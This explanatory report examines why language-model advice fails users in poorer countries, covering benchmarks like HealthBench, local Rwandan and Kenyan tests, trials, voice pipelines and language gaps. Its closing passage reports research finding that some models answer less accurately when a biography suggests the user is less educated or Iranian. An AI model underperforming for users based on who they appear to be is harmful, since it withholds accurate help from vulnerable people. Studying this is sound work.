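# How language model advice fails for users far from where it was evaluated

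## How advice from a language model is tested and how it reaches an outcome

A language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. People now ask these models about illness, crops, schoolwork and business, and many of them live far from the places where developers tested the models. Microsoft (2026) estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South (loosely, the world's poorer countries) used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 27.5% in the Global North. Whether the advice helps these users depends largely on what happens after the model answers.

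In 2023 a Kenyan milk seller used a business assistant on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers had set it up for a trial with small-business owners, and *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reproduces the messages. The seller asked what to add that would go well with milk. The assistant offered five ideas: tea and coffee, cereal and porridge, bread and pastries, sweeteners, and other dairy products. The seller typed "5", received five steps for moving into other dairy products, and typed "2" to learn how to find suppliers. Later the seller wrote that no reliable supplier had turned up and that customers did not like the new products. The assistant suggested a survey, free samples and smaller packs. The seller later reported that yoghurt had not worked and asked again what to add. The assistant replied with a new list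 that began with cheese making.

Each answer is sensible on its own. The first list included a reminder to check local demand and costs, and the next included a warning about cold storage. A reviewer who saw only the text would have found few faults and could not have known about the missing supplier. It is also unclear what the seller would have done without the assistant. Bread might have sold, or the seller might have tried yoghurt anyway.

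Advice from a language model goes through five steps. First, a user describes a situation, usually leaving things out, as when the seller never mentioned a refrigerator. The model answers, and the user decides which advice to follow, if any. An outcome follows, such as a sale, a recovery or a spoiled batch. Finally, someone who could improve the system may or may not learn of the outcome. The yoghurt's failure is in the conversation log only because the seller chose to write back.

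Many of these users live in a low-resource setting, a place short of trained staff, equipment, money or records, most often in a low- or middle-income country. The Star's *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025) describes one in southern Malawi. A support agent there typically serves 150 to 200 farmers and brings a smartphone for those who don't have one. Waiting for the chatbot's answers to load sometimes takes up most of an hour-long meeting.

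### Grading an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with a scoring rule, which developers use to test a model before or apart from real use. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, gives a small example for a pregnancy helpline. Graders compare each answer with an ideal one written by a person and give up to five points each for relevance, empathy and completeness. An answer telling a woman that her concern about her angry mother-in-law is not medical scores 10 points out of 15, or 67%. An answer about feeling hot and itchy scores 80%. An answer offering to connect a woman with a headache, vomiting and trouble seeing to a nurse scores 93%. The average is 80%, which gives a family quarrel the same weight as a possible emergency, and the 93% does not depend on whether a nurse picks up the call.

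Evaluators distinguish process measures, which track how someone did the work, from outcome measures, which track what resulted. The share of feverish patients whom a clinic tests for malaria is a process measure, and the share who are well a week later is an outcome measure. Better testing may not cure any more patients if the clinic has run out of malaria drugs.

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which draws on 30 experts, arranges evaluation in four levels along roughly the same path:

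- Model: does the AI system perform as intended?
- Product: do people take it up and keep using it?
- User: does it change what they know, feel and do?
- Impact: does it improve learning, health, income or another outcome that the product exists to improve?

Benchmarks are used at the model level, where the playbook's minimum is an expert review of the system's responses in 30 to 50 sample interactions. Passing at this level guarantees little about results at later levels. For example, students can use a tutoring app heavily without learning much.

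### Reading the result of a trial

A randomized trial chooses by chance which people or groups receive a tool, so researchers can attribute later differences to the tool. In the milk seller's trial, 322 business owners got the assistant and 318 got links to business guides.

The average effect is the mean difference in outcome between people with the tool and people without it. An uneven effect differs between kinds of user. If an assistant raises the monthly income of five shopkeepers by 1,000 shillings each and lowers that of five others by the same amount, the average effect is zero, though all ten incomes changed. The Kenyan trial had a somewhat similar result. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, its published version, reports an average effect that the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and losses for owners who had been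 doing badly at the start.

Trials report results in marks, shillings or symptom scores, which cannot be compared directly. Researchers therefore often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread. In the Kenyan comparison group, monthly profit during the trial averaged 25,699 shillings with an SD of 27,924. An effect of 0.1 SD would be about 2,800 shillings a month, or 11% of average profit. Among businesses with more similar profits, 2,800 shillings would be a larger effect in SDs, so an effect in SDs is hard to interpret without knowing how much results vary within the group.

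Every estimate from a sample carries error. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI use is 2.07 percentage points lower in countries whose main language has little text online, after adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age. The interval runs from 0.38 to 3.76. It excludes zero, so "no gap" fits the data poorly, but both a trivial gap and one of nearly four points remain plausible. Two of the paper's three alternative methods gave intervals that just included zero. An interval that includes zero does not show that there is no effect, and a wide one mostly shows that the study was too small to tell.

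Medical studies often give an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 of 100 patients stay ill under usual care, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 stay ill with the tool, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. The odds ratio is 0.11 divided by 0.25, or 0.44, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The risk of staying ill has halved, but a reader could easily take 0.44 to mean a 56% cut. The error is larger when the event is common. If the number who stay ill falls from 60 in 100 to 50 in 100, the risk has fallen by only a sixth, but the odds ratio is 0.67, which could be misread as a cut of a third.

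### The real effect and the benchmark score

Let x stand for a situation: who the user is, what they face and what they have to work with. Let a stand for a suggestion in the model's answer. Then

**real effect = Σₓ p(x) × [ Σₐ c(a, x) × v(a, x) ]**

Here p(x) is the share of real requests that come from situation x, and c(a, x) is the chance that a user in that situation adopts suggestion a. The last term, v(a, x), is the gain that follows, over what the user would otherwise have done. Ignoring the answer counts as a suggestion with a gain of zero, and v is negative where the advice leaves someone worse off. The inner sum is the expected gain in one situation, and the outer sum averages over situations according to how often they occur. The benchmark score is simpler:

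**benchmark score = Σₓ q(x) × r(x)**

where q(x) is the share of the test that deals with situation x and r(x) is a grader's rating of the answer. It has no counterpart to c, since nobody adopts anything in a benchmark.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) propose a measure close to v called utility, which is the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the system. They would keep it as a list of separate indicators for each kind of user, goal and setting, because "aggregation is itself a form of concealment". The real effect as defined here is an aggregate, so it can conceal an uneven effect. The unevenness is visible in the inner sums, one per situation.

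An invented example shows how the benchmark score can rise while the real effect of the advice falls. Some shopkeepers have a refrigerator and others run a kiosk without one. An old model's advice to all of them is to write down who owes them money. They all do this, and each gains 100 shillings a week. Graders give that answer 60 out of 100. A new model's answer has two options, stocking yoghurt or cutting prices. In a shop with a refrigerator, yoghurt brings in 400 shillings a week and the price cut loses 300. In a kiosk, the yoghurt spoils and the owner loses 300, while the price cut breaks even. Graders like the fuller answers and give them 90 for the shop and 70 for the kiosk. Since 80% of the test cases are shops with refrigerators, the benchmark score rises from 60 to 86.

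If real users match the test and choose well, the real effect rises too. Each of the other rows in the table changes one condition and leaves the score at 86.

| Condition | New model's real effect (shillings a week) | Old model's |
|---|---|---|
| Users match the test and choose well | 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 0 = 320 | 100 |
| p differs from q: 80% of real users run kiosks | 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 0 = 80 | 100 |
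| Users choose badly: half the refrigerator owners cut prices | 0.8 × (0.5 × 400 − 0.5 × 300) + 0.2 × 0 = 40 | 100 |
| r differs from v: yoghurt sells poorly and brings 75, which graders could not foresee | 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 0 = 60 | 100 |

These faults can combine. If 80% of users run kiosks and half of those stock yoghurt, the real effect is −40 shillings, and the users would do better without the assistant.

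All three gaps occur in practice. For the mix of situations, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) uses 230 scenarios to test whether advice strays from the user's goal. The paper acknowledges as limitations that every scenario is in English, that the clinical, legal and financial cases refer to American systems, and that its authors wrote the prompts. Using real questions only partly helps. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy and security advice, takes its questions from Reddit, but the paper acknowledges that people might have asked differently had they known a language model would reply.

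The user's choice matters little if every suggestion would help about equally. Otis and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which some ideas would lower a business's performance and others would raise it. Two owners can then read identical advice and get very different results because they choose different ideas.

*HelpBench* notes that experts who rate advice may value different things from the people who need the help. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports more worrying evidence from two Nigerian clinics. Academic reviewers preferred the care plans that health workers had made with an LLM's help, but doctors who saw the same patients observed little or no improvement.

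### Distance from the test

A user is far from the test when it gives little weight to situations like theirs, when they make different choices than its designers assumed, or when a grader's rating poorly reflects the advice's value to them. Users can be far from the test in location, language, skill or resources.

Users who are distant in place live with different laws, diseases, prices and institutions. Distance in language is harder to infer from a user's country than it seems. Misra and colleagues found that 9.9% of working-age people in low-resource-language countries used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere, but they classified each country by one dominant national language. Under that rule, Chad and Cameroon count as high-resource, whatever people speak at home. Distance in skill means that two users can get the same list of advice and only one of them can spot the item that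 would ruin the business.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) attempts to measure distance in resources directly. It has an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, score each response from 1 to 5 on several points, including whether the model identified the user's hidden situation and whether the user could do what it recommends, given their body, the law and the institutions within reach. Every model scored lower on the second of these, by 24% on average. The drop was 17% for proprietary models and 30% for open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. A model can apparently recognize that someone is poor or in danger and still recommend something that person cannot do. The judge agreed well with annotators from the regions concerned (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Nobody tried to follow the advice, however, so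 the second score is only the judge's estimate of whether a user could.

A user can be close to the tests in one respect and far from them in another. For example, a graduate in Nairobi who writes in English is close to most tests in language but far from them in location. Trial participants can also differ from other users. The Kenyan trial recruited through advertisements on Meta's platform, and 53% of its participants had completed college, so its result may not hold for a market trader who left school at twelve.

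### What users would otherwise have had

The definition of v includes what would have happened otherwise, which is easy to overlook. The Star reports that Alex Maere, a farmer in Malawi whose soil a cyclone had stripped away, planted potatoes on a chatbot's suggestion and sold more than $800 worth. The chatbot may well deserve the credit, but sales are not profit, and no one can say what he would have earned from another crop or from following the same support agent's advice without the app.

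Measuring an assistant's effect requires a comparison group, because users' results can change without it. Among the Kenyan owners who got the assistant, average monthly profit rose 37%, from 19,010 shillings before the trial to 25,987 during it. In the comparison group it rose 28%, from 20,097 to 25,699. The two groups ended only 288 shillings apart, and most of the growth among owners with the assistant would have happened without it.

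A fair test compares the model with the help that users would have had without it. The Center for Global Development points out that this is not always "nothing"; it may be a human teacher, a simpler chatbot or a paper form. A mediocre answer about a child's fever can be very useful if no nurse is available, but even a better answer can do harm if it persuades a parent to stay at home when they would otherwise have walked to a competent clinic.

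## What benchmarks measure, and what locally built ones add

A benchmark score depends on who wrote the questions and who decided what a good answer contains. OpenAI released a health benchmark, HealthBench, in 2025. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists HealthBench among the tests the company uses to measure its models' progress.

### How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes how OpenAI made them with 262 physicians from 60 countries. A language model wrote most of the conversations from lists the physicians drew up. OpenAI filtered out irrelevant, unrealistic or inconsistent conversations, and physicians then wrote a set of grading rules, called a rubric, for each one that remained.

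A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. The test has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese. An LLM judge (GPT-4.1) checks each criterion separately and awards all of its points or none. An answer's score is its total divided by the most points it could earn.

Suppose a mother asks about a baby with a fever. An invented rubric gives 10 points for telling her to see a clinician today, 6 for asking the baby's age and 4 for explaining how to give fluids, and subtracts 8 for recommending aspirin. An answer that sends her to a clinician today and explains how to give fluids, but doesn't ask the baby's age and recommends aspirin, earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points out of 20, or 30%. Without the aspirin recommendation, it would earn 14 points, or 70%.

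On HealthBench, a good answer is therefore one that contains what a few physicians listed. Several physicians agreed in advance on the wording of 34 criteria, on matters such as emergency referral, but physicians can still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that 94.1% of the cases it studied had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are ties.

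### Whether the rules suit rich health systems

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that rubrics based on expert opinion can turn regional habits and doctors' personal preferences into a standard. They think the problem is worse for poorer countries, because HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases and its rules may conflict with local guidelines. They propose tying each criterion to a clinical guideline, weighting it by the strength of the evidence and letting local conditions override it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that they ran no evaluation.

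Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp assistant on sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. It answered 244 of 330 HealthBench questions and got consistently low scores. When asked which fish are safe to eat in pregnancy, it recommended low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu and katla, and lost points because the rubric listed fish sold mainly in the United States. When asked about the cost of a contraceptive coil, it answered that government hospitals fit one free and that pharmacies sell the device for about 150 to 300 rupees, but the rubric gave points for American insurance rules and a price in dollars.

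These low marks are clearly wrong for an assistant that serves only Mumbai. A general chatbot often doesn't know where its user lives, so an answer that covers several countries may be sensible. Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and wanted medicines, perhaps herbal. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a doctor. The rubric awarded points for naming antidepressants, which would be little use to her without a prescription, but she arguably needed a stronger push towards care. The study gives examples rather than a count, and some of its authors work for the foundation that built Myna Bolo.

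OpenAI does not appear to have replied directly to Mutisya and colleagues. The best evidence against their charge concerns HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 tasks for clinicians. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, used a language model to compare 985 clinical criteria with medical guidelines. It found a supporting passage for 881 of them (89%) and a contradiction for only 28, so most of these criteria are evidently more than personal opinion. But a criterion that matches a rich country's guideline can still be wrong for a rural Kenyan clinic. The original HealthBench is hard to check this way because, as *GAPS* (2025) objects, its rubrics do not state the evidence behind each criterion.

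### Questions from Rwandan health workers

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from the questions of community health workers in Rwanda, who have narrow training and often provide a patient's first care. The researchers trained 101 of these workers in four districts to describe typical cases, including the patient's symptoms and history, what the worker thought and did, and what the worker wanted to ask. The workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Local nurses screened the recordings and accepted 5,609, of which 1,133 concerned malaria and 802 maternal and newborn health.

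Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then wrote answers. So did five models, all released by early 2025: Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, an open medical model. Six senior Rwandan doctors scored the answers to a random sample of 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria:

- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- accuracy of knowledge
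- logical reasoning
- absence of irrelevant content
- absence of important omissions
- how severe any harm could be
- how likely harm would be
- clarity
- understanding of the local context
- absence of demographic bias

The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the doctors could not agree, leaving 506.

Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 out of 5 and GPT-4o averaged 4.48. On the English questions, the models ranged from 4.56 for Gemini-2 to 3.99 for Meditron. All five scored higher than the local clinicians. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average and by at least 0.38 on every criterion. The practitioners scored fairly well on avoiding irrelevant content (4.02) and lowest on including everything important (3.38).

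The models also answered another 105 questions in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's answers were unusable, and the other four models' scores fell by an average of 0.15 points but remained higher than the clinicians'. A model's answer cost $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda and $0.0035 in English, whereas the researchers paid a general practitioner $5.43 per answer.

### Kenyan cases and Kenyan guidelines

For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues collected 7,606 vignettes from 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties. The vignettes are written descriptions of cases, used in place of real patients. Screening left 5,107 with usable answers from doctors, and the researchers sampled 507 across 12 areas of nursing. More than half of the 51 doctors who wrote answers had less than a year's experience. In July and August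 2025, five models answered the same vignettes: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. Six family physicians graded all the answers without being told who had written them.

| Quality of the answer (5 is best) | Doctors | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out little critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Could do little harm if followed | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
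| Contains little irrelevant material | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Avoids demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The doctors and the models had slightly different tasks. The researchers asked the doctors to answer as they would when advising a nurse, so the doctors could assume the nurse knew the basics. They told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya. A typical doctor's answer had 100 words, while the models' median lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. This difference in length may also have revealed which answers came from a model.

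Longer answers may get better marks simply for being long. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) found that each extra standard deviation of length in the Rwandan answers raised the odds of a higher score from a human grader by about 20%. If the Kenyan graders behaved similarly, length alone would not explain gaps of a point or more. It could explain more of the gap on omissions, since a short answer has to leave things out.

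The graders often disagreed with each other. Their agreement (kappa) ranged across criteria from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models' answers. The gap between models and doctors is large enough to hold despite this disagreement, but small differences between models mean little.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) built a test from Kenya's national guidelines, much as Mutisya's group recommends in its critique of HealthBench. They cut the guidelines into passages and gave relevant ones to Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite, which used them to write cases, multiple-choice questions and answers with reasons, in English and Swahili. Kenyan physicians refined these, and experts reviewed them blind. The dataset, Alama Health QA, has thousands of questions on common outpatient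 conditions. Some of its measures assess whether a model detects a rare case or adapts its advice to the setting.

Graders using Alama can check answers against a guideline rather than rely on opinion. However, questions written from a guideline are unlikely to raise problems it leaves out, and a nurse asking about a patient may face those problems. The Alama paper reports significant gaps in the models' performance on its local scenarios. Models also did worse on the earlier *AfriMed-QA* (2024), a set of 15,275 African medical questions, than on questions from American exams. These results are for models from 2025 or earlier.

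### The case for the models

The Rwandan and Kenyan comparisons give good reason to think that models can help. The models were rated better in both countries, by different graders, including on possible harm. In Kenya, o3 outscored the doctors even on attention to local conditions, averaging 4.86 to their 4.33.

Parts of the Kenyan design also favoured the doctors. They wrote their answers in a workshop with no patients waiting, usually taking 10 to 15 minutes per case, and the researchers excluded 231 of those answers as poor or incomplete before the comparison.

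Many health workers have no doctor to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a report of a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics. The Rwandan clinicians were imitating a remote advice service that did not exist. A community health worker's real alternative may be a colleague with the same training or nobody.

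### Newer models

Companies run new models on HealthBench and its successor much sooner than anyone runs them on local tests. *MDIA* (2026) lists HealthBench Professional scores of 43.7% for physicians, 48.1% for GPT-5.4 and 59.0% for ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI has also reported results for GPT-5.5 Instant, which it released in May 2026. Newer models such as GPT-5 have graded the Rwandan answers, but there appear to be no published results for their own answers to the Rwandan questions.

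*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) partly updates the Kenyan results by testing newer open models on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, which may or may not come from the same pool as the 507. Ren wanted to choose a model for an assistant that nurse-midwives in Zanzibar could use on a phone without internet. An LLM judge checked how many of the key facts in a reference answer each model conveyed. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model that needs a server, conveyed between 30% and 55% of them, depending on its instructions. Gemma 4 E4B, which fits on a phone, conveyed 28% with the instructions Ren chose for the assistant.

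An older phone model, Gemma 3n, conveyed 35% with the same instructions, but the judge flagged 11 of its answers as dangerous, compared with one from Gemma 4. One of the 11 gave about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. A second model agreed with about ten of the 11 flags and rejected the one against Gemma 4, though no clinician has checked them. Gemma 3n also had the higher HealthBench score, so a developer who relied on that score would have chosen the more dangerous model. The Kenyan cases exposed the difference mainly because Ren had the judge rate each answer for harm, which can be done with questions from any country.

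### What a written question leaves out

Local authors bring the mix of test questions closer to the mix of real ones, and local graders are more likely to know what a clinic can do. But the questions in these tests are tidier than the ones a model would receive in use. The Rwandan workers were told to include every essential detail, such as the patient's age and sex, and the nurses then rejected 21% of the recordings, some for missing information. In Kenya, about a third of the vignettes did not reach the final pool, some because they were incomplete. A health worker using the model can send an incomplete question and still get an answer.

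A model given a written case also cannot examine the patient or ask further questions. If a health worker reports a child with a cough, a good adviser might ask for the child's breathing rate before giving advice. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a newer benchmark with 333 tasks, the model has to question a simulated patient and order tests before it records a diagnosis. This measures whether the model gathers the information it needs, though a simulated patient may be easier to question than a frightened parent.

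The graders read each answer in full, but a nurse with a queue of patients may act on only part of a 1,000-word reply. Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that health workers might not follow the advice at all.

No patient in either comparison received care based on the answers, so the ratings of harm are doctors' predictions. Mwaniki and colleagues add that the doctors' low scores may partly reflect sensible allowances for cost and the supply of medicines. A doctor who leaves out a blood test because the nearest laboratory has closed can score lower than a model that recommends it, even though the patient will not get the test in either case.

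## What the model is told, and in which language

A model can use only the facts that reach it, and a fact can be lost at several points on the way. A health worker looking after a child with a cough may never count the child's breaths, so nobody learns that the child is breathing too fast. The worker may count them but leave the number out of the question, because it seemed unimportant or because typing is slow. Or the worker may say the number aloud and the speech recognition software may get it wrong. The advice may be equally bad in each case, but the remedies differ. Training in how to examine a child could help with the first problem but not the last, which needs better speech recognition.

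### Symptoms missing from the health worker's note

The Nigerian clinic study tested whether missing symptoms were the reason on-site doctors saw little benefit from an LLM's advice. Twenty-one community health workers with three-year diplomas saw patients at two private clinics in Kano between January and May 2025. For each patient, the worker wrote a note with the symptoms, examination findings, diagnosis and plan, and an LLM commented on it. A doctor then examined the same patient independently. Abaluck and colleagues had told patients to repeat to the doctor anything they had told the health worker, so the study has two descriptions of each patient.

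For 659 patients, the researchers later replaced the health worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the doctor's, but kept the health worker's diagnosis and plan. They ran the new notes through the LLM with the original prompt. GPT-5 then judged whether following each of the LLM's suggestions would bring the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's or move it further away.

| Suggestions per 100 patients | Health worker's description | Doctor's description |
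|---|---|---|
| Drugs and lab tests: closer to the doctor's plan | 86 | 98 |
| Drugs and lab tests: further away | 92 | 83 |
| All suggestions: closer | 198 | 199 |
| All suggestions: further away | 132 | 125 |

With the doctor's description, the LLM made about 13 more useful suggestions about drugs and tests per 100 patients and nine fewer unhelpful ones. Most of that improvement came from lab tests. The changes for drugs alone, and for all suggestions together, were too small to distinguish from zero. Missing symptoms therefore explain some of the bad advice, but the LLM still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

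The paper offers two explanations for what remains but cannot separate them: the doctors' descriptions may also have been incomplete, or the LLM may have interpreted the same findings differently. Better information could contribute even less than the table suggests. A doctor who suspects a urinary infection probably writes down the symptoms that point to one, which would steer the LLM towards the doctor's plan. But the doctor's plan is an imperfect standard. The doctors ordered an anaemia test for only four of the 49 patients whose blood tests later showed the condition.

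The test also cannot show whether the health workers missed a symptom or noticed it but didn't write it down. To recover such facts, the prompt instructed the LLM to suggest further questions for the patient. The LLM averaged 1.2 suggestions per patient about the symptoms or the examination, such as measuring a high blood pressure again. By GPT-5's count, the health workers acted on only about a fifth of these. The real figure may be higher, since a worker who checked something and found nothing new could have left the note unchanged.

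### Facts that users had but did not pass on

A randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, comes closer to isolating what users leave out, because its participants had the facts in front of them. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where Bean is a doctoral researcher, the study had 1,298 online participants chosen to represent adults in the UK. They read descriptions of medical problems and had to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some could consult one of three LLMs, and a comparison group used other methods, such as web search or their own judgement.

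The models did well when given the scenarios directly, according to the summary of the study in an updated version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024). But Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using the same models identified the problem only 35% of the time on average, compared with more than 40% for people using Google. Those using the models were also no better than the comparison group at deciding what to do. The models were among the best available in late 2024, and Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told the magazine they were so accurate that their medical knowledge would be hard to improve.

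About half of the mistakes appeared to come from what users typed, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant described severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The scenario was about gallstones, but the participant had left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that participants often did not know what information the models needed.

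The users' omissions are only part of the explanation. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026). Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis, so part of the gap between the model alone and people using it arose after the model had answered.

Everyone in the study was in the UK, so the study provides some evidence about the mechanism but little about how large the loss would be in a low-resource setting. A farmer typing in a second language on a small screen might leave out more, while someone in real pain might omit less because they have a stronger reason to describe it carefully and can check where it hurts. But that person would also have to notice the relevant symptoms, which the study's participants could read.

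Farmers leave out different facts, such as what they grew on the plot before, how much fertilizer is already in the soil and which supplies they can afford. The right advice depends on these facts. When agronomists in Kenya and India wrote test questions for farming assistants, they therefore struggled to write nontrivial ones with a single correct answer.

### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

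Many users cannot type their questions or have no internet connection. *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*, from the global health nonprofit PATH, describes rural health workers who have no smart device or internet access and rely on an ordinary mobile phone. A service for them has to work by voice, which adds several steps between the question and the model.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services, built in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar between late 2023 and early 2025 with Gates Foundation funding. In the paper's example, a bean farmer waiting for rain in Kenya's Embu County phones an advisory service and asks in Swahili when to plant.

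1. A speech recognition model turns the recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation model turns the text into English.
3. The system classifies the question as one about beans that requires weather information, and fetches a forecast.
4. An LLM finds planting advice for Kenyan beans in a collection of vetted documents and writes an answer in English.
5. The translation model turns the answer into Swahili, and a speech model reads it out.

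The farmer's question mentioned her crop and county but not the late rain, which was why she called. The service got that information from the forecast. It can look up facts that someone else records, such as weather, soil type and market prices, but not what she planted last year.

Each conversion can also change the question. In Hindi, a farmer may pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum". One system transcribed this as the similar-sounding "machchharon", which the translation model rendered as "mosquitoes". Two of the best translation models treated some spellings of the word for paddy rice as a word for money. Such words are common in farming but rare elsewhere, so software that handles everyday Hindi well can still misinterpret a farmer's question.

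If the software turns a farmer's question about mushrooms into a grammatical question about mosquitoes, the input gives the model little sign of the error. The farmer at least knows from the answer that something went wrong. But if the software gets a quantity or the name of a pest wrong, the answer may sound plausible and the farmer may act on it.

### How errors add up

Suppose that speech recognition, translation and the model's answer are each right for 90% of questions, and that their errors are unrelated. The share of questions that get through all three is

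**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729**

or about 73%. Translating the answer back and reading it aloud, at 90% each, would bring the share down to 59%. Three components that each look good can thus produce a service that fails more than a quarter of its users.

The errors may well be related. If the same noisy recordings caused every failure, 90% of questions would pass all three stages without error, and if no two stages ever failed on the same question, 70% would. The share can also fall below 70%, because a translation model that is right for 90% of clean sentences may do much worse on the output of a speech recognizer. If its accuracy on that output is 60%, the share falls to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 49%.

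Something similar happened with Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. Three organizations collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers, validated 76 hours of it and trained the best Gikuyu speech recognition model available at the time. The model performed very well on its own, and the problem appeared only when they added translation, which made the results substantially poorer. Collis and colleagues suspect that the cause was the marks on the letters u and i. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, and the speech model did not always write these marks the way the test data did. Native speakers can cope with the variation, but the translation models gave substantially different translations depending on which marks were present.

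A model could recover some of the details missing from a question by asking the caller for them. The report lists this among the improvements that farming services still need. In a voice service, though, every extra exchange adds another wait and another chance of a conversion error. One team cut its service's average delay by a factor of 25 to bring it to just under ten seconds.

Using fewer stages should reduce both delays and errors. Leading LLMs can already translate and reason in one step for languages such as Swahili and Hindi, and some accept speech directly. This avoids passing garbled sentences from one program to the next. Using fewer stages may not help Gikuyu speakers much yet, because LLMs still perform poorly in languages with very little text or recorded speech, according to the report.

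### Whether the language itself lowers the quality

Even with a perfect transcript, a model may answer less accurately in one language than in another. Evidence from 2026 suggests this depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on the same engineering questions in Persian and English. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same in both languages, and Grok 4 scored slightly higher in English, by 2.5 percentage points. But answers to individual questions often changed with the language, which the average scores don't show.

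*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about teaching young children to read, found a much larger gap between English and Swahili. It grouped models by the hardware they need.

| Where the model runs | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 91% | 79% |
| Workstation | 61% | 41% |
| Phone or tablet | 47% | 24% |

A school with a good connection can use a cloud model, which scores 12 points lower in Swahili than in English. A school without one has to use a smaller model, which scores 44 points lower than the cloud model in English and drops another 23 points in Swahili. The users most likely to need a small model are also less likely to be able to use it in English.

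In the Rwandan benchmark, most models did only slightly worse when the questions were in Kinyarwanda, so a less widely used language need not be a serious obstacle. But the questions were clean text. Rutunda and colleagues had linguists translate the English versions, and no health worker has a linguist to translate during a consultation.

### When the user seems less educated

A question also contains clues about who wrote it, and models may respond to them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by putting different short biographies before the same multiple-choice questions, varying the person's education, country and command of English. The table shows the share of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly in one of their experiments.

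| Biography before the question | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

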